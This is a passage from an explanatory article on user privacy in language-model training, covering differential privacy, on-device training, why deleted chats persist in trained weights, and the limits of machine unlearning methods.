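The keyboard models have only a few million weights, and differential privacy reduces performance more in a general language model. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights trained from scratch with ε = 2. Google detected no memorization, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its guarantee also applies to single passages of 1,024 tokens, not to everything a user wrote.

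The noise that differential privacy adds hides unusual people most effectively, which is the method's purpose but also its main drawback. If only 200 users write in a certain dialect, the model may not learn it. Opt-outs and selection effects already leave small groups underrepresented, and differential privacy can make this worse.

**On-device training** leaves the text on the user's phone. The phone computes an update to the model and sends only that update to a server, which averages the updates from many phones. There is then no central database of raw text for a hacker to copy or a contractor to read. The shared model can still memorize text, which is why Google combines on-device training with differential privacy. Developers also can't inspect the data to find out why a model got worse. Phones are too weak to train a large chatbot's model, and the conversation has to reach the company's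 servers anyway to get an answer.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes another option for businesses, a system that checks for misuse while keeping logs in cloud storage that the customer controls. This protects the logs from a theft at Anthropic, but the customer then has to secure them.

### Why deleting a chat does not remove it from a model

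When a user deletes a chat, the company can drop it from its logs and from future training data, though even that may take time. From May to September 2025, for example, a US court order in a copyright case required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

Removing a chat from the training data doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. The model's weights contain no separate entry for the chat, because every example adjusted the same weights and later updates built on the result. Subtracting the chat's original update wouldn't remove its influence, since the later updates would also have been slightly different without it. Anthropic tells users who turn training off that their earlier chats will remain part of models it has already trained.

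The only sure way to remove a memorized chat from a model is to retrain without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2021) describes a way to do this with less computation, by dividing the training data among separate models and combining their predictions. With 20 models, a deletion requires retraining only one of them, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which would make a language model much worse.

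Methods that require less computation adjust the trained model to make the unwanted text less likely. They can damage related abilities, and they may hide the text without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested several such methods and found that the models retained 21 percent of the material they were supposed to forget. Storing the same weights with less precision, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83 percent. The methods had suppressed the material through small changes to the weights, and rounding the weights largely erased those changes.

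Memorized chats disappear mainly when companies retire old models and train new ones from scratch on data that no longer include those chats. A company that keeps updating the same weights may never remove them. If the old model wrote some of the new model's training examples, the new model can still learn text that the old one memorized, even after the original chat has been removed from the data.
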